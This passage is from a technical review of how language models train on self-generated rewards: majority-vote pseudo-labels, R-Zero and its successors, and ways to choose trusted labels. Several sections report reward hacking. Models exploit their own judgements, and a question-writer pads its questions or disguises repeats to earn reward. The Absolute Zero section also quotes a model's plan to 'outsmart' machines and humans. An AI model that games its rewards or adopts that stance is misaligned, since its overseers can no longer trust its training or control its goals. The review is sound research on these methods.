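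A broader test used 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the gradients of all the problems in a batch and applies the sum to shared parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect by itself, but many wrong labels can have a large effect if they push the parameters in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times a single push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

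Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers on five models. After they corrected for the noise from sampling different problems, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. They then replaced the votes with true rewards and flipped some of them, either at random or by response length. The table shows the cosine between the resulting update and the one from unflipped rewards, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Values slightly above 1 come from the noise correction.

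| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Training would still push the model the right way if 30% of the rewards were flipped at random, but slightly the wrong way if that many were flipped according to the same rule. In these measurements, majority-vote errors behaved like random flips.

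The effect also appeared on new problems. Before training with votes, the 4B model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as would be expected from chance variation between samples. Training with true answers still worked better. On a set of 500 problems, the majority answer among 64 attempts was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training with votes and 84.5% after training with true answers.

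These runs stopped long before the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse. Even over nine steps, the voting errors from different steps had a slight common direction, so they accumulated faster than random errors would. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so an early gain does not prove that the votes contained useful information.

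Their explanation also implies that voting is most dangerous when the model misunderstands a rule that appears in many problems. Its wrong votes then all push training in the same direction, and a larger batch doesn't help. If the model misreads one problem because of an odd phrase, the error is isolated and other problems can outweigh it.

### Why small datasets are safer

Unexpectedly, the model collapsed when trained on larger sets of problems but not on smaller ones. He et al. trained the 1.7B model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

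Shafayat and colleagues found similar stability when they trained a model on the 30 problems of one AIME competition. The model soon gave a single answer to each problem, and once all the rollouts in a group agree, the problem stops affecting training. A large problem set, or a system that writes its own problems, keeps supplying ones on which the model's answers still differ. It may then be easier for the model to learn to give the same answer to every problem than to learn a consistent answer for each one.

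He and colleagues found that the model also stayed closer to its starting point when trained on a small set. The KL divergence after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Voting is therefore fairly safe for adapting a model to a short list of questions, although it makes the model's wrong answers permanent along with its right ones.

### Three measures of reward bias

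Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure how self-made rewards go wrong. For each rollout, let r be the reward that training uses, r\* the reward a checker with the correct answer would give, and r̃ the reward based only on the votes of the model that wrote it. Their three measures are

noise = average of |r − r\*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − p/(1 − p)

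Here p is the success rate. Over-reward is the average amount by which r exceeds r\* in rollouts where it does, and under-reward is the average shortfall.

Suppose 60% of the rollouts give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one and 10% give another wrong answer. A hard vote gives the majority answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. A frequency reward gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the votes.

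| Answer | Share of rollouts | True reward | Hard vote | Error of hard vote | Frequency reward | Error of frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 60% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right answer | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Other wrong answer | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Weighting the errors by the share of rollouts gives a noise of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for the hard vote and 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.58 for the frequency reward. Training changes less than this drop suggests, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Switching from the hard vote to the frequency reward only lowers the wrong majority's advantage from +0.82 to +0.78, so training reinforces it almost as strongly. The right answer is penalized less, with its advantage rising from −1.22 to −0.89.

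Both rewards have a coupling of 1, the maximum, because they depend only on the model's own votes. High coupling strengthens good updates when the majority is right and bad updates when it is wrong.

Skew is harder to interpret. A negative value should indicate too much over-reward. In the example, the hard vote over-rewards 60% of the rollouts and under-rewards 30%, yet its skew is 0.3/0.6 − 0.3/0.7 = +0.07, because most of the rollouts are wrong and random errors would produce even more over-reward. The bias appears only across several problems. Adding an equal number of rollouts on an easy problem, with a correct majority and a 90% success rate, raises the average success rate to 60% without adding any vote errors, and the skew falls to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

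### Which errors do the damage

Tan and colleagues tested the three kinds of bias separately. They trained a 1.5B Qwen model on artificial arithmetic problems, adding controlled errors to the true rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Errors that followed the model's own predictions did more harm than errors independent of them.

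In another test, they used ordinary majority votes and corrected some of the errors during training.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that over-reward is the main obstacle. The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a wrong majority usually over-rewards more rollouts than it under-rewards. In the example above, half of the over-rewarded rollouts would be as many as all of the under-rewarded ones.

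The most useful result is the 96.0% reached by correcting all over-rewards. When a wrong majority loses its reward and the right answer doesn't gain one, every rollout on that problem has a reward of zero, so the problem gives GRPO no training signal. The correction therefore has the same effect as discarding every problem with a wrong majority, and it was enough to match training with true rewards, which reached 93.2% on the same kind of problem. A system that could recognise its wrong majorities would not need the right answers, at least when it votes correctly on enough other problems to learn the skill.

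### An ensemble of voters

Tan and colleagues try to weaken wrong majorities by letting several models vote. Their main experiment starts with two copies of a 7B maths model.

1. Each model writes eight rollouts for a problem, and the system pools all 16. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The system calculates a confidence α in that answer from its share of the votes, giving more weight to rollouts whose tokens had high probabilities.
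3. Each rollout's reward is α times the hard vote plus 1 − α times the frequency reward.
4. The system limits how many rollouts with each answer enter the update. The limit is about 8α for the majority answer, and about 8 times (1 − share of the votes) for any other answer.
5. Each model trains on a different part of the problem set, so that the models become less alike. After training, the system merges them into one model.

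Suppose the pool contains ten rollouts with the same wrong answer, five with the right answer and one with a third answer, and that α is 0.6. The system keeps only five of the ten wrong rollouts but all six of the others, so the wrong answer's share of the update falls from 63% to 45%. Each of the five still earns a reward of about 0.85, compared with 0.13 for a correct rollout, so the update still favours the wrong answer.

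The strongest competing method was *Co-rewarding* (2025), which has the model also vote on a rephrased version of each question. This can expose errors that depend on the wording. The table shows average accuracy and pass@8, in per cent, on six maths benchmarks after training on the DAPO problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
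| Frequency reward | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Votes with rephrased questions | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True rewards | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The ensemble scored 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) above the best other self-rewarding method and 1.4 points (3.6%) below training with true rewards. All the self-rewarding methods reduced pass@8, which suggests that they narrowed the range of solutions the model tried. Novelty rewards are meant to prevent this narrowing.

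The gap was much wider on the artificial arithmetic problems, which the models are unlikely to have seen before, than on competition maths, where the results nearly matched. An ensemble of four 1.5B models reached 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best other self-rewarding method and 93.2% for true rewards. Pass@16 fell from 89.2% before training to 75.8% afterwards.

### When all the voters are wrong

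The ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree. If all 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, the problem produces no update and the error stays. If only 15 give that answer, the confidence is about 0.94, so the system keeps about eight of those rollouts and reinforces the answer.

In the main experiment, selecting rollouts had a limited benefit when the ensemble's majority was wrong, reducing the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%. The system kept 11.3 of the 16 rollouts on average in these cases, only slightly fewer than the 12.0 it kept when the majority was right. Selection changes which answers enter the update more than it reduces the influence of bad votes.

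The two models also started out identical, so they began with the same blind spots. Training on different problems made them diverge for a while. The joint vote was 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average member at the start of training. This advantage rose to 4.9 points, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Models from different families should help more, because blind spots vary between models, but Tan and colleagues did not test such an ensemble.

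When models vote on a label, the independence of their errors matters more than the number of voters. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they always make the same errors. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores of several verifiers without using any known correct answers, by controlling for the dependence between the verifiers. It usually matched or beat alternatives that used some correct labels. The tests involved choosing among finished answers, where mistakes do not feed back into training.

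### Choosing which votes to trust

A simpler approach is to train only on problems where the vote is clear. Shafayat and colleagues ranked the DAPO problems by the share of rollouts that gave the majority answer and kept the top third. Training collapsed much later, and over three passes through the data the model became about as accurate as one trained with true answers on the full set. Choosing the problems by true success rate worked similarly. But selecting for high agreement also keeps problems that the model gets wrong in the same way almost every time.

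Shafayat et al. also tried using votes from the original model throughout training. This kept training stable, because the model could no longer change the pseudo-labels by changing its answers, and gave about the same accuracy as fresh votes. Fixed votes can still fail in some settings. He et al. generated one set of rollouts and reused it, with the same rewards, for 1,024 updates. The model came to agree completely with the original votes, and its accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero. A third option is to stop training at the peak, which a validation set with true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find.

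Voting on the final answer also fails to catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) train the model to prefer solutions in which it is confident about the reasoning as well as the answer. They report higher accuracy than existing self-training methods on six benchmarks. Like ExGRPO's entropy rule, this method still favours faulty reasoning when the model is confident in it.

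### Checking instead of voting

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, so a model may recognise mistakes that it can't avoid making. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, by having the model judge its own solutions. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judgements, which became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, while the model's true success rate kept rising. Training with these judgements worked better than rewarding low entropy. An instruction-tuned version of the model started with an accuracy above 60% and finished above 80%.

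Countdown is a favourable case, because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. In Tan and colleagues' test on competition maths, the model's accuracy fell by about half, to 13.4%, after it trained on its own judgements of its answers. Checking a long mathematical argument may require the understanding the model lacked when it wrote it.

Training the verifier alongside the model can also fail. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes a test in which a model used majority votes as pseudo-labels while learning to verify and revise its own solutions. The verifier gradually stopped recognising correct solutions, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. CoVerRL avoids this by training the verifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and changing the training algorithm. It then uses the verifier to filter the pseudo-labels. Without this filter, performance dropped even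 though the model had more data to train on. Freezing the verifier also lowered performance, because it no longer gave useful feedback for correcting solutions.

A verifier that learns only from majority votes can learn the errors in those votes. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) instead uses a few questions with trusted answers to train a separate verifier to tell the model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The verifier then scores the model's solutions to a large set of unlabelled questions, and the model trains on those for which the verifier's prediction has low entropy. The method still selects by confidence, but the confidence comes from a verifier that has learned from the model's known mistakes. The verifier can reject an answer that the model gives every time, provided the model made similar mistakes on the labelled questions.

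## What happens when the system also writes its own problems?

The voting methods in the previous section used problems that people had written. A system that writes its own problems never runs out of them, and it can aim each new one at what is currently hard for it. But then nobody outside the system decides what it practises. New problems also let training on votes continue, and models trained on votes tended to collapse when they had a large supply of problems.

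### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. They take turns training with GRPO, and each round has three stages.

1. The Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger trains for five steps on a reward that is highest when half of the answers agree.
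2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver answers each of these ten times too, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The system keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
3. The Solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. A rollout earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

The Challenger's reward for a question is

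reward = max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − c)

where p is the Solver's agreement rate and c is a penalty for repetition. To calculate c, the system groups similarly worded questions and takes the group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question unlike any other loses 1/128, or 0.008, while each of 32 near copies loses 0.25.

Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with the p(1 − p) argument, where p is the success rate. R-Zero has no known correct answers to check against, so it uses the agreement rate instead. Here is how three questions would score without the penalty.

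| Question | The Solver's ten answers | Success rate | Agreement rate | Challenger's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five right, five wrong in different ways | 50% | 50% | 1 | Kept with the right label |
| B | Six times the same wrong answer, four times the right one | 40% | 60% | 0.8 | Kept with the wrong label |
| C | Ten times the same wrong answer | 0% | 100% | 0 | Discarded |

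Question A works as intended. Question B trains the Solver towards the wrong answer, as any wrong majority vote does.

The Solver answers question C confidently but wrongly, and R-Zero treats it the same way as a question the Solver has mastered. The Solver never trains on it, and the Challenger gets no reward for writing it. Questions that split the Solver's votes earn a reward of up to 1, so training makes the Challenger less likely to write questions like C, and the curriculum it generates moves away from the Solver's blind spots.

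An easy question can also earn a high reward if it is ambiguous. "How many months have 28 days?" can be answered 1 or 12, depending on the reading. A Solver that gives each answer half the time earns the Challenger the maximum reward, even though the split comes from the wording. Huang and colleagues point out that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, and that the filter removes such cases, but it still lets through a question with two equally popular readings.

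### What the Solver gains

Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%. Its average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3% to 31.2%, although the Challenger had written only maths questions. The abstract gives gains of 6.5 and 7.5 points. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that match both gains in the abstract, and its general reasoning average includes the maths score.

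The Solver's maths average reached only 45.0% with questions from an untrained Challenger, so training the Challenger mattered. The table shows the effect of removing other parts of the method. Its maths score for the full method is slightly lower than the one in the main results.

| Version | Maths average (%) | General average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Zero | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.8 | 28.7 |
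| Without the three-to-seven filter | 47.4 | 26.7 |

R-Zero also came within a point of training on human-labelled problems, which gave the same model an average of 50.6% on the maths benchmarks. Training on both kinds of problem together gave 51.0%. In another test, running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems beat training on the labelled problems alone by 2.35 points.

The gains were smaller outside the Qwen family. Two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, improved by 2.7 and 2.1 points in maths. Since Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, the OctoThinker results are probably a better guide to how much the method itself contributes.

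### The pseudo-labels get worse

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against answers from stronger models. They also tested a version in which one model plays both roles. All figures are percentages.

| Round | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini | Labels correct, one model in both roles | Maths score, two models | Maths score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
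| 1 | 79 | 71 | 63 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69 | 56 | 47 | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63 | 49 | 33 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| 4 | not tested | 42 | 34 | 46.5 | 43.9 |

The first two columns of label accuracy both describe the standard method, yet they differ by 8 to 14 points. They come from different judge models, which may have seen different questions. GPT-4o judged 200 questions per round, and the analysis treated all its answers as correct. Model-written questions have no answer key, so a judge's mistakes affect the result, and a badly posed question may have no right answer. The exact accuracy is therefore uncertain, but both judges found a large fall. Gemini probably judged the one-model version, because the two-model figures reported alongside it match Gemini's.

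One reason for the fall is that the questions get harder. The Solver from the end of round 1 answered 59% of the round-1 questions correctly, 53% of those from round 2 and 47% of those from round 3. The Challenger's reward also encourages questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is least reliable on those.

The one-model version had worse labels in every round, and its maths score peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it both writes and answers the questions.

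### Why the gains disappear

R-Zero eventually made models of every tested size worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round and the 4B model after three. In the runs by Li and colleagues, the 4B model's maths average fell from 49.1% after round 3 to 42.9% after round 5, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6%. The 8B model's average fell less, from 54.7% to 53.1%.

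Huang and colleagues found that wrong pseudo-labels don't fully explain the decline. The 0.6B model started to get worse earlier, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49% were. Label accuracy in any given round was about the same for both models, probably because each Challenger adapts its questions to its own Solver.

This rules out a single level of label noise at which all models fail. Noise may still be harmful, since a larger model may just tolerate more of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on data it generates also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

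Later work supports the point about variety. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the questions R-Zero wrote during training. A measure of how many different word pairs the questions contained fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but mainly because the questions had become far longer. Longer questions score as more varied on a word-based measure and are harder to answer, so the Challenger can earn its reward by padding its questions.

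### Letting Python decide

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which came out a few months before R-Zero, gets its answers by running code rather than by taking votes. One model proposes and solves tasks about short Python programs. Given a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, the model proposes a new task by producing a program and an input. The system runs the program twice and rejects the task if the program crashes, gives two different outputs or uses a package from a list of risky ones. Otherwise, the output becomes a trusted answer.

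Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second element, and the input is [3, 1, 2]. The output is 2. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

- Deduction gives the model the program and the input, and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives it the program and the output, and asks for an input that fits. Python would accept [2, 5, 1] as well as the original list.
- Induction gives it several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and asks for the program. Python tests the result on pairs the model hasn't seen.

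If the model always predicts 3 for the deduction task, running the program in Python still shows that the answer is wrong. During training, the method compares each reward with the average for the same type of task, whereas GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem. A wrong answer that the model gives every time therefore still scores below average and becomes less likely.

A 7B Qwen coding model raised its average score across coding and maths from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its maths score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had trained only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Larger Qwen models gained more, and a Llama model gained 3.2 points.

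Running the code shows whether an answer is right, but the proposer still chooses the tasks. Its reward is 1 minus the model's success rate, or zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, so a task the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. As in R-Zero, then, the proposer has no incentive to write tasks that expose a consistent mistake. A task that requires a new idea also earns the same reward as one that requires tedious arithmetic if the model solves both equally often. And if the proposer never writes tasks about some kind of program, running code can't reveal the model's mistakes on it.

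In an ablation, training the proposer raised the average score only from 45.4% to 46.8%. Showing the proposer earlier tasks mattered more, since the average fell to 43.8% without them. Code execution doesn't check the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The Llama version once wrote of a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

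### Problems from documents

Most subjects have no check equivalent to running the code. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents as the outside source. As the Challenger, the model reads a passage, writes a question about it and extracts the answer from the text. Then, as the Reasoner, it has to answer the question with the same parameters but without seeing the passage.

With 20,000 documents, SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8% to 44.9% on eleven benchmarks. R-Zero reached 39.5% and Absolute Zero 40.7% in the same comparison. In a separate test, SPICE scored 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them.

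SPICE also tests the agreement rate when it serves only as a measure of difficulty. Liu and colleagues kept the documents as the source of answers and changed the Challenger's reward. A reward based on the variance of right and wrong answers gave 44.9%, R-Zero's agreement-based reward gave 43.6%, and Absolute Zero's gave 40.7%. Measuring difficulty by agreement instead of variance therefore lowered the score by only 1.3 percentage points over a whole run, so the greater danger in R-Zero probably comes from using the same votes as labels.

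A document can contradict an answer the model gives consistently, but SPICE makes little use of such cases. If all eight of the Reasoner's answers to a question are wrong, the variance is zero and the Challenger's reward is 0.04 out of 1. The Reasoner learns nothing from the question because all eight answers get the same reward. One correct answer in eight raises the Challenger's reward to 0.37 and lets the Reasoner learn. The model can also misread a passage and extract the wrong answer, which then becomes the trusted label.

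### A small amount of human data

R-Few, proposed by Yu and colleagues, adds human examples to both halves of R-Zero. The Challenger gets zero to five of them before writing each question. The Solver trains on human and Challenger-written questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The human examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

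On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 41.9% before training and 48.2% with R-Zero. R-Few reached 49.9% with 1% of WebInstruct and 50.7% with 5%. An 8B model trained with R-Few and 5% of WebInstruct scored 56.7%, slightly above the 56.0% of a model trained on the whole collection. Five per cent is still about 11,600 examples, which is small only compared with the full collection.

The length and variety of R-Few's questions stayed stable during training. Most of its questions still get their labels from votes, so the human examples help partly by keeping the Challenger close to questions that people would ask. The human examples can also correct a confident error directly, but only if they happen to cover it.

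### Questions that only look different

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch. The Challenger can therefore avoid the penalty by repeating a question from an earlier round or retelling the same problem with a new story. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may share few words with one about cars and their wheels but require the same equations. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare R-Zero's new questions with similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds.

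R-Diverse stores questions from all earlier rounds. A code model turns each new question into a short program that would solve it, with generic variables in place of details such as chickens or cars. The system converts the program into an embedding and penalises the Challenger if that embedding is too close to that of any single stored program or to the collection as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training data, to prevent forgetting.

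R-Diverse raised the maths average of Qwen3-4B-Base in each of five rounds, from 42.6% to 52.6% overall. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, which is lower than R-Zero's. The final score was 49.6% without the stored questions and 50.5% without the comparison of programs.

R-Diverse still uses majority votes as labels, so its results suggest that a lack of variety caused much of R-Zero's decline. The evidence isn't conclusive, because more varied questions might also have more accurate labels. Comparing programs also works only for questions that a program can solve.

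### Practising weak skills

Wrong answers to different questions can have the same cause, which a measure of difficulty doesn't reveal. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) describes DiagEvo, a system that looks for these causes. It gives a second language model two solutions to the same question, one that matches the majority answer and one that doesn't. The second model finds the first step where the reasoning differs and describes the error in general terms.

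One example is the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives x = 3 ± 2√3, but only the larger value works, because x must be greater than 5. One attempted solution skipped this check. The diagnostician recorded the cause, and the Challenger wrote new questions that required similar checks. Average agreement on these questions rose from 48% to 66% and then to 75%. Above 70%, the system marks a cause as "Mastered" and stops targeting it directly.

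DiagEvo also filters the votes more strictly. The most common answer must have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With 12 answers, a seven-to-four split passes but a six-to-four split fails.

With a 4B diagnostician, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 53.5% on nine benchmarks, against 47.9% for R-Zero. The 8B model's maths average peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and slipped to 71.4% by round 7, so it still declined, but later. Wei and colleagues measured label accuracy against human-checked answers. Without the diagnosis or the stricter filter, 83% of the labels were correct after the first round and 65% after the fifth. Adding the diagnosis raised the fifth-round figure to 72%, and adding both raised it to 75%.

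A "failure" here means only that a solution disagrees with the majority. If the majority is wrong, the diagnostician may record a correct step as the error, and the Challenger will then write questions to train the Solver not to take that step. "Mastered" likewise means only that the Solver's answers agree. If the Solver makes the same mistake every time, there are no failures to diagnose, and the mistake can count as mastery. Wei and colleagues also used 600 labelled questions to choose the settings and decide when to stop.

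The table compares the four successors on Qwen3-4B-Base. Each row uses a different set of benchmarks or a different evaluation, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Source of labels | Untrained (%) | R-Zero (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: SPICE | Documents | 35.8 | 39.5 | 44.9 |
| Yu and colleagues: R-Few with 5% human data | Votes and human answers | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
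| Li and colleagues: R-Diverse | Votes | 42.6 | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| Wei and colleagues: DiagEvo | Votes with a clear lead | 41.8 | 47.9 | 53.5 |

Small differences in score mean little, even on the same benchmarks. For the same nine tests, Yu and colleagues list SPICE at 51.4% and Wei and colleagues list it at 50.2%.

### Questions about images

The same problems appear in models that answer questions about pictures. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies R-Zero's method to unlabeled photographs, charts and other images. Pseudo-label accuracy, as measured by a third judge, ChatGLM-Flash, fell from 72% to 65% and then 61% over three rounds. Over the same rounds, the average score of a 3B model rose from 30.6% to 47.3%.

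About half of that rise comes from a yes-or-no test of visual hallucination, where the score went from 33% to 91%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the untrained model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, 2026) ran VisPlay on three newer Qwen models, and the average changed by less than 0.3 points in either direction.

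Heakl and colleagues, whose work also appeared in September, asked people to check 500 self-generated questions. They found that 24% of majority-vote labels were wrong, as were 18% of labels from a model acting as judge. Their own method, VQS, computes the answers:

1. The model turns an image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions.
2. A program that people wrote in advance picks a question, for example how many mugs there are, and works out the answer from the record.
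3. The model checks each fact behind the answer separately, with a yes or no.
4. The system discards questions that the model can answer without the image, and questions that the Solver gets right every time or never.

People judged 94% of the resulting answers correct, compared with 76% of those chosen by majority vote. VQS raised the average scores of the 2B, 4B and 8B models across ten benchmarks by 3.18, 2.32 and 2.43 points, respectively. The best competing method raised them by 1.01, 1.04 and 0.66 points. After three rounds, the 2B model's gain reached 3.84 points.

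Asking about one fact at a time makes each judgement easier, but the judgement still comes from the model. If it mistakes a white dog for a cat, it may write "cat" in the record and then confirm that the picture contains a cat. The program would then give the wrong number of cats, even though its arithmetic was correct. People also wrote the question templates, so they decided in advance which skills the model could practise.

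### Is the Solver's own judgement a ceiling?

Training on problems that no person wrote has produced large gains. R-Zero came within a point of the results from training on human-labelled maths problems, and its gains extended to subjects it hadn't been trained on. Its successors delayed the decline.

The phrase "without human data" needs some qualification, because the starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text. R-Zero's main results for the 4B model come from the end of round 3, just before its performance dropped, and identifying that round requires a test with known answers. DiagEvo also relies on a second model, and R-Diverse relies on a code model.

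Sceptics argue that a Solver that grades itself can become more consistent but can't learn what it doesn't already know. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) formalise this argument in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*. Their method repeatedly revises a pool of questions without training the question-writer, and favours revisions that split the Solver's votes more evenly. The results were close to R-Zero's in 52% to 61% less time, although part of the time saved on the Qwen models may come from using fewer questions.

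Deng and colleagues prove, for an idealised version, that the accuracy of a single answer approaches that of the starting model's majority vote. Suppose the starting model answers correctly 40% of the time, but its majority vote is right on 60% of questions. Training could then raise the accuracy of single answers to about 60%, which is a large gain, without changing any of the majority answers. The sharpening theorem for votes leads to the same expectation.

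The proof guarantees this improvement but doesn't rule out a greater one. It assumes conditions under which the Solver's most common answer to each question stays the same, but in practice that answer can change. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, training on votes corrected some wrong majority answers on new problems.

Such corrections are a side effect, however. When the votes supply the labels, the reward doesn't favour a right answer over a popular wrong one. Better variety, diagnosis and filtering can raise the share of questions on which the majority is right, but they can't reveal where the system is wrong, as running code or consulting a document can. Even with such checks, Absolute Zero and SPICE give the question-writer little or no reward for a problem that the Solver always gets wrong, so training does little to encourage more problems like it.

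## Where should a limited supply of trusted labels go?

A computer can produce some trusted labels almost instantly by running a short program, but most require a person to work through a proof, examine a scan or compare two essays. People can do this for only a small share of what a system produces, and the system's own uncertainty usually determines which items they check. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the standard arrangement for photographs. A person checks whether a picture shows a cat only if the model's confidence is low, so nobody checks a picture of a white dog that the model labels a cat with high confidence.

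Trusted labels can improve the next training step and reveal errors that nobody knew about, but the cases that suit one purpose are often poor choices for the other.

### True answers for a fifth of the problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied how to choose which problems get true answers when only a few are available and majority votes label the rest. They trained Qwen3 models on DAPO's 17,398 maths problems. At each step, the model attempted each of 64 problems eight times, and the system could request true answers for 20% of the problems, or about 13.

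If the vote on a problem is right, the true answer changes nothing. If the vote is wrong, the true answer changes the advantages of the rollouts, and the size of that change is what Wang and colleagues call the corrective advantage gap:

gap = ‖A − Ã‖₂

A is the list of eight advantages calculated from the true answer, and Ã is the list calculated from the vote. The gap is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

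In their example, two of the eight rollouts answer 3, two answer 4, one answers 10, one answers 6 and two give no answer. The system breaks the tie in favour of 3, but the correct answer is 6. The vote gives the two rollouts that answered 3 an advantage of +1.73 each and the others −0.58. The true answer gives the one correct rollout +2.65 and the others −0.38. The gap is 4.41. The same formula gives these values for other groups of eight:

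| Rollouts | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority answer is right | 0 |
| Six give the same wrong answer, two are right | 5.66 |
| Six give the same wrong answer, two give other wrong answers | 2.83 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |

The last row shows the confident error. All eight advantages are zero with or without the true answer, so a system that ranks problems by the gap between the two cases would never request a label for this one.

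Wang and colleagues prove that the larger the gap, the less closely the two updates can agree in direction. If the rollouts' gradients are equally long and unrelated, the cosine between the updates is 1 − gap²/(2G), where G is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, a gap of 4.41 gives a cosine of −0.22, and a gap of 5.66 gives −1, so the vote pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction.

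### Predicting the value of a label

The gap depends on the true answer, so the system can't calculate it before requesting the label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts the gap with two small neural networks.

1. The first network estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. Its inputs include the language model's internal state at the end of each rollout, the lengths of the rollouts and the split of the votes.
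2. The problems with the highest estimates keep their pseudo-labels. They make up a quarter of the batch for the 4B and 8B models and a tenth for the 1.7B model. The system multiplies their advantages by the estimated probability, so that less reliable votes count for less.
3. For each remaining problem, the second network assumes that the vote is wrong and predicts how many of the other rollouts are right. Each possible number implies a gap, and the system averages these gaps by their probabilities.
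4. The system requests true answers to the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch, and leaves the rest out of the update.
5. Both networks train on the new true answers.

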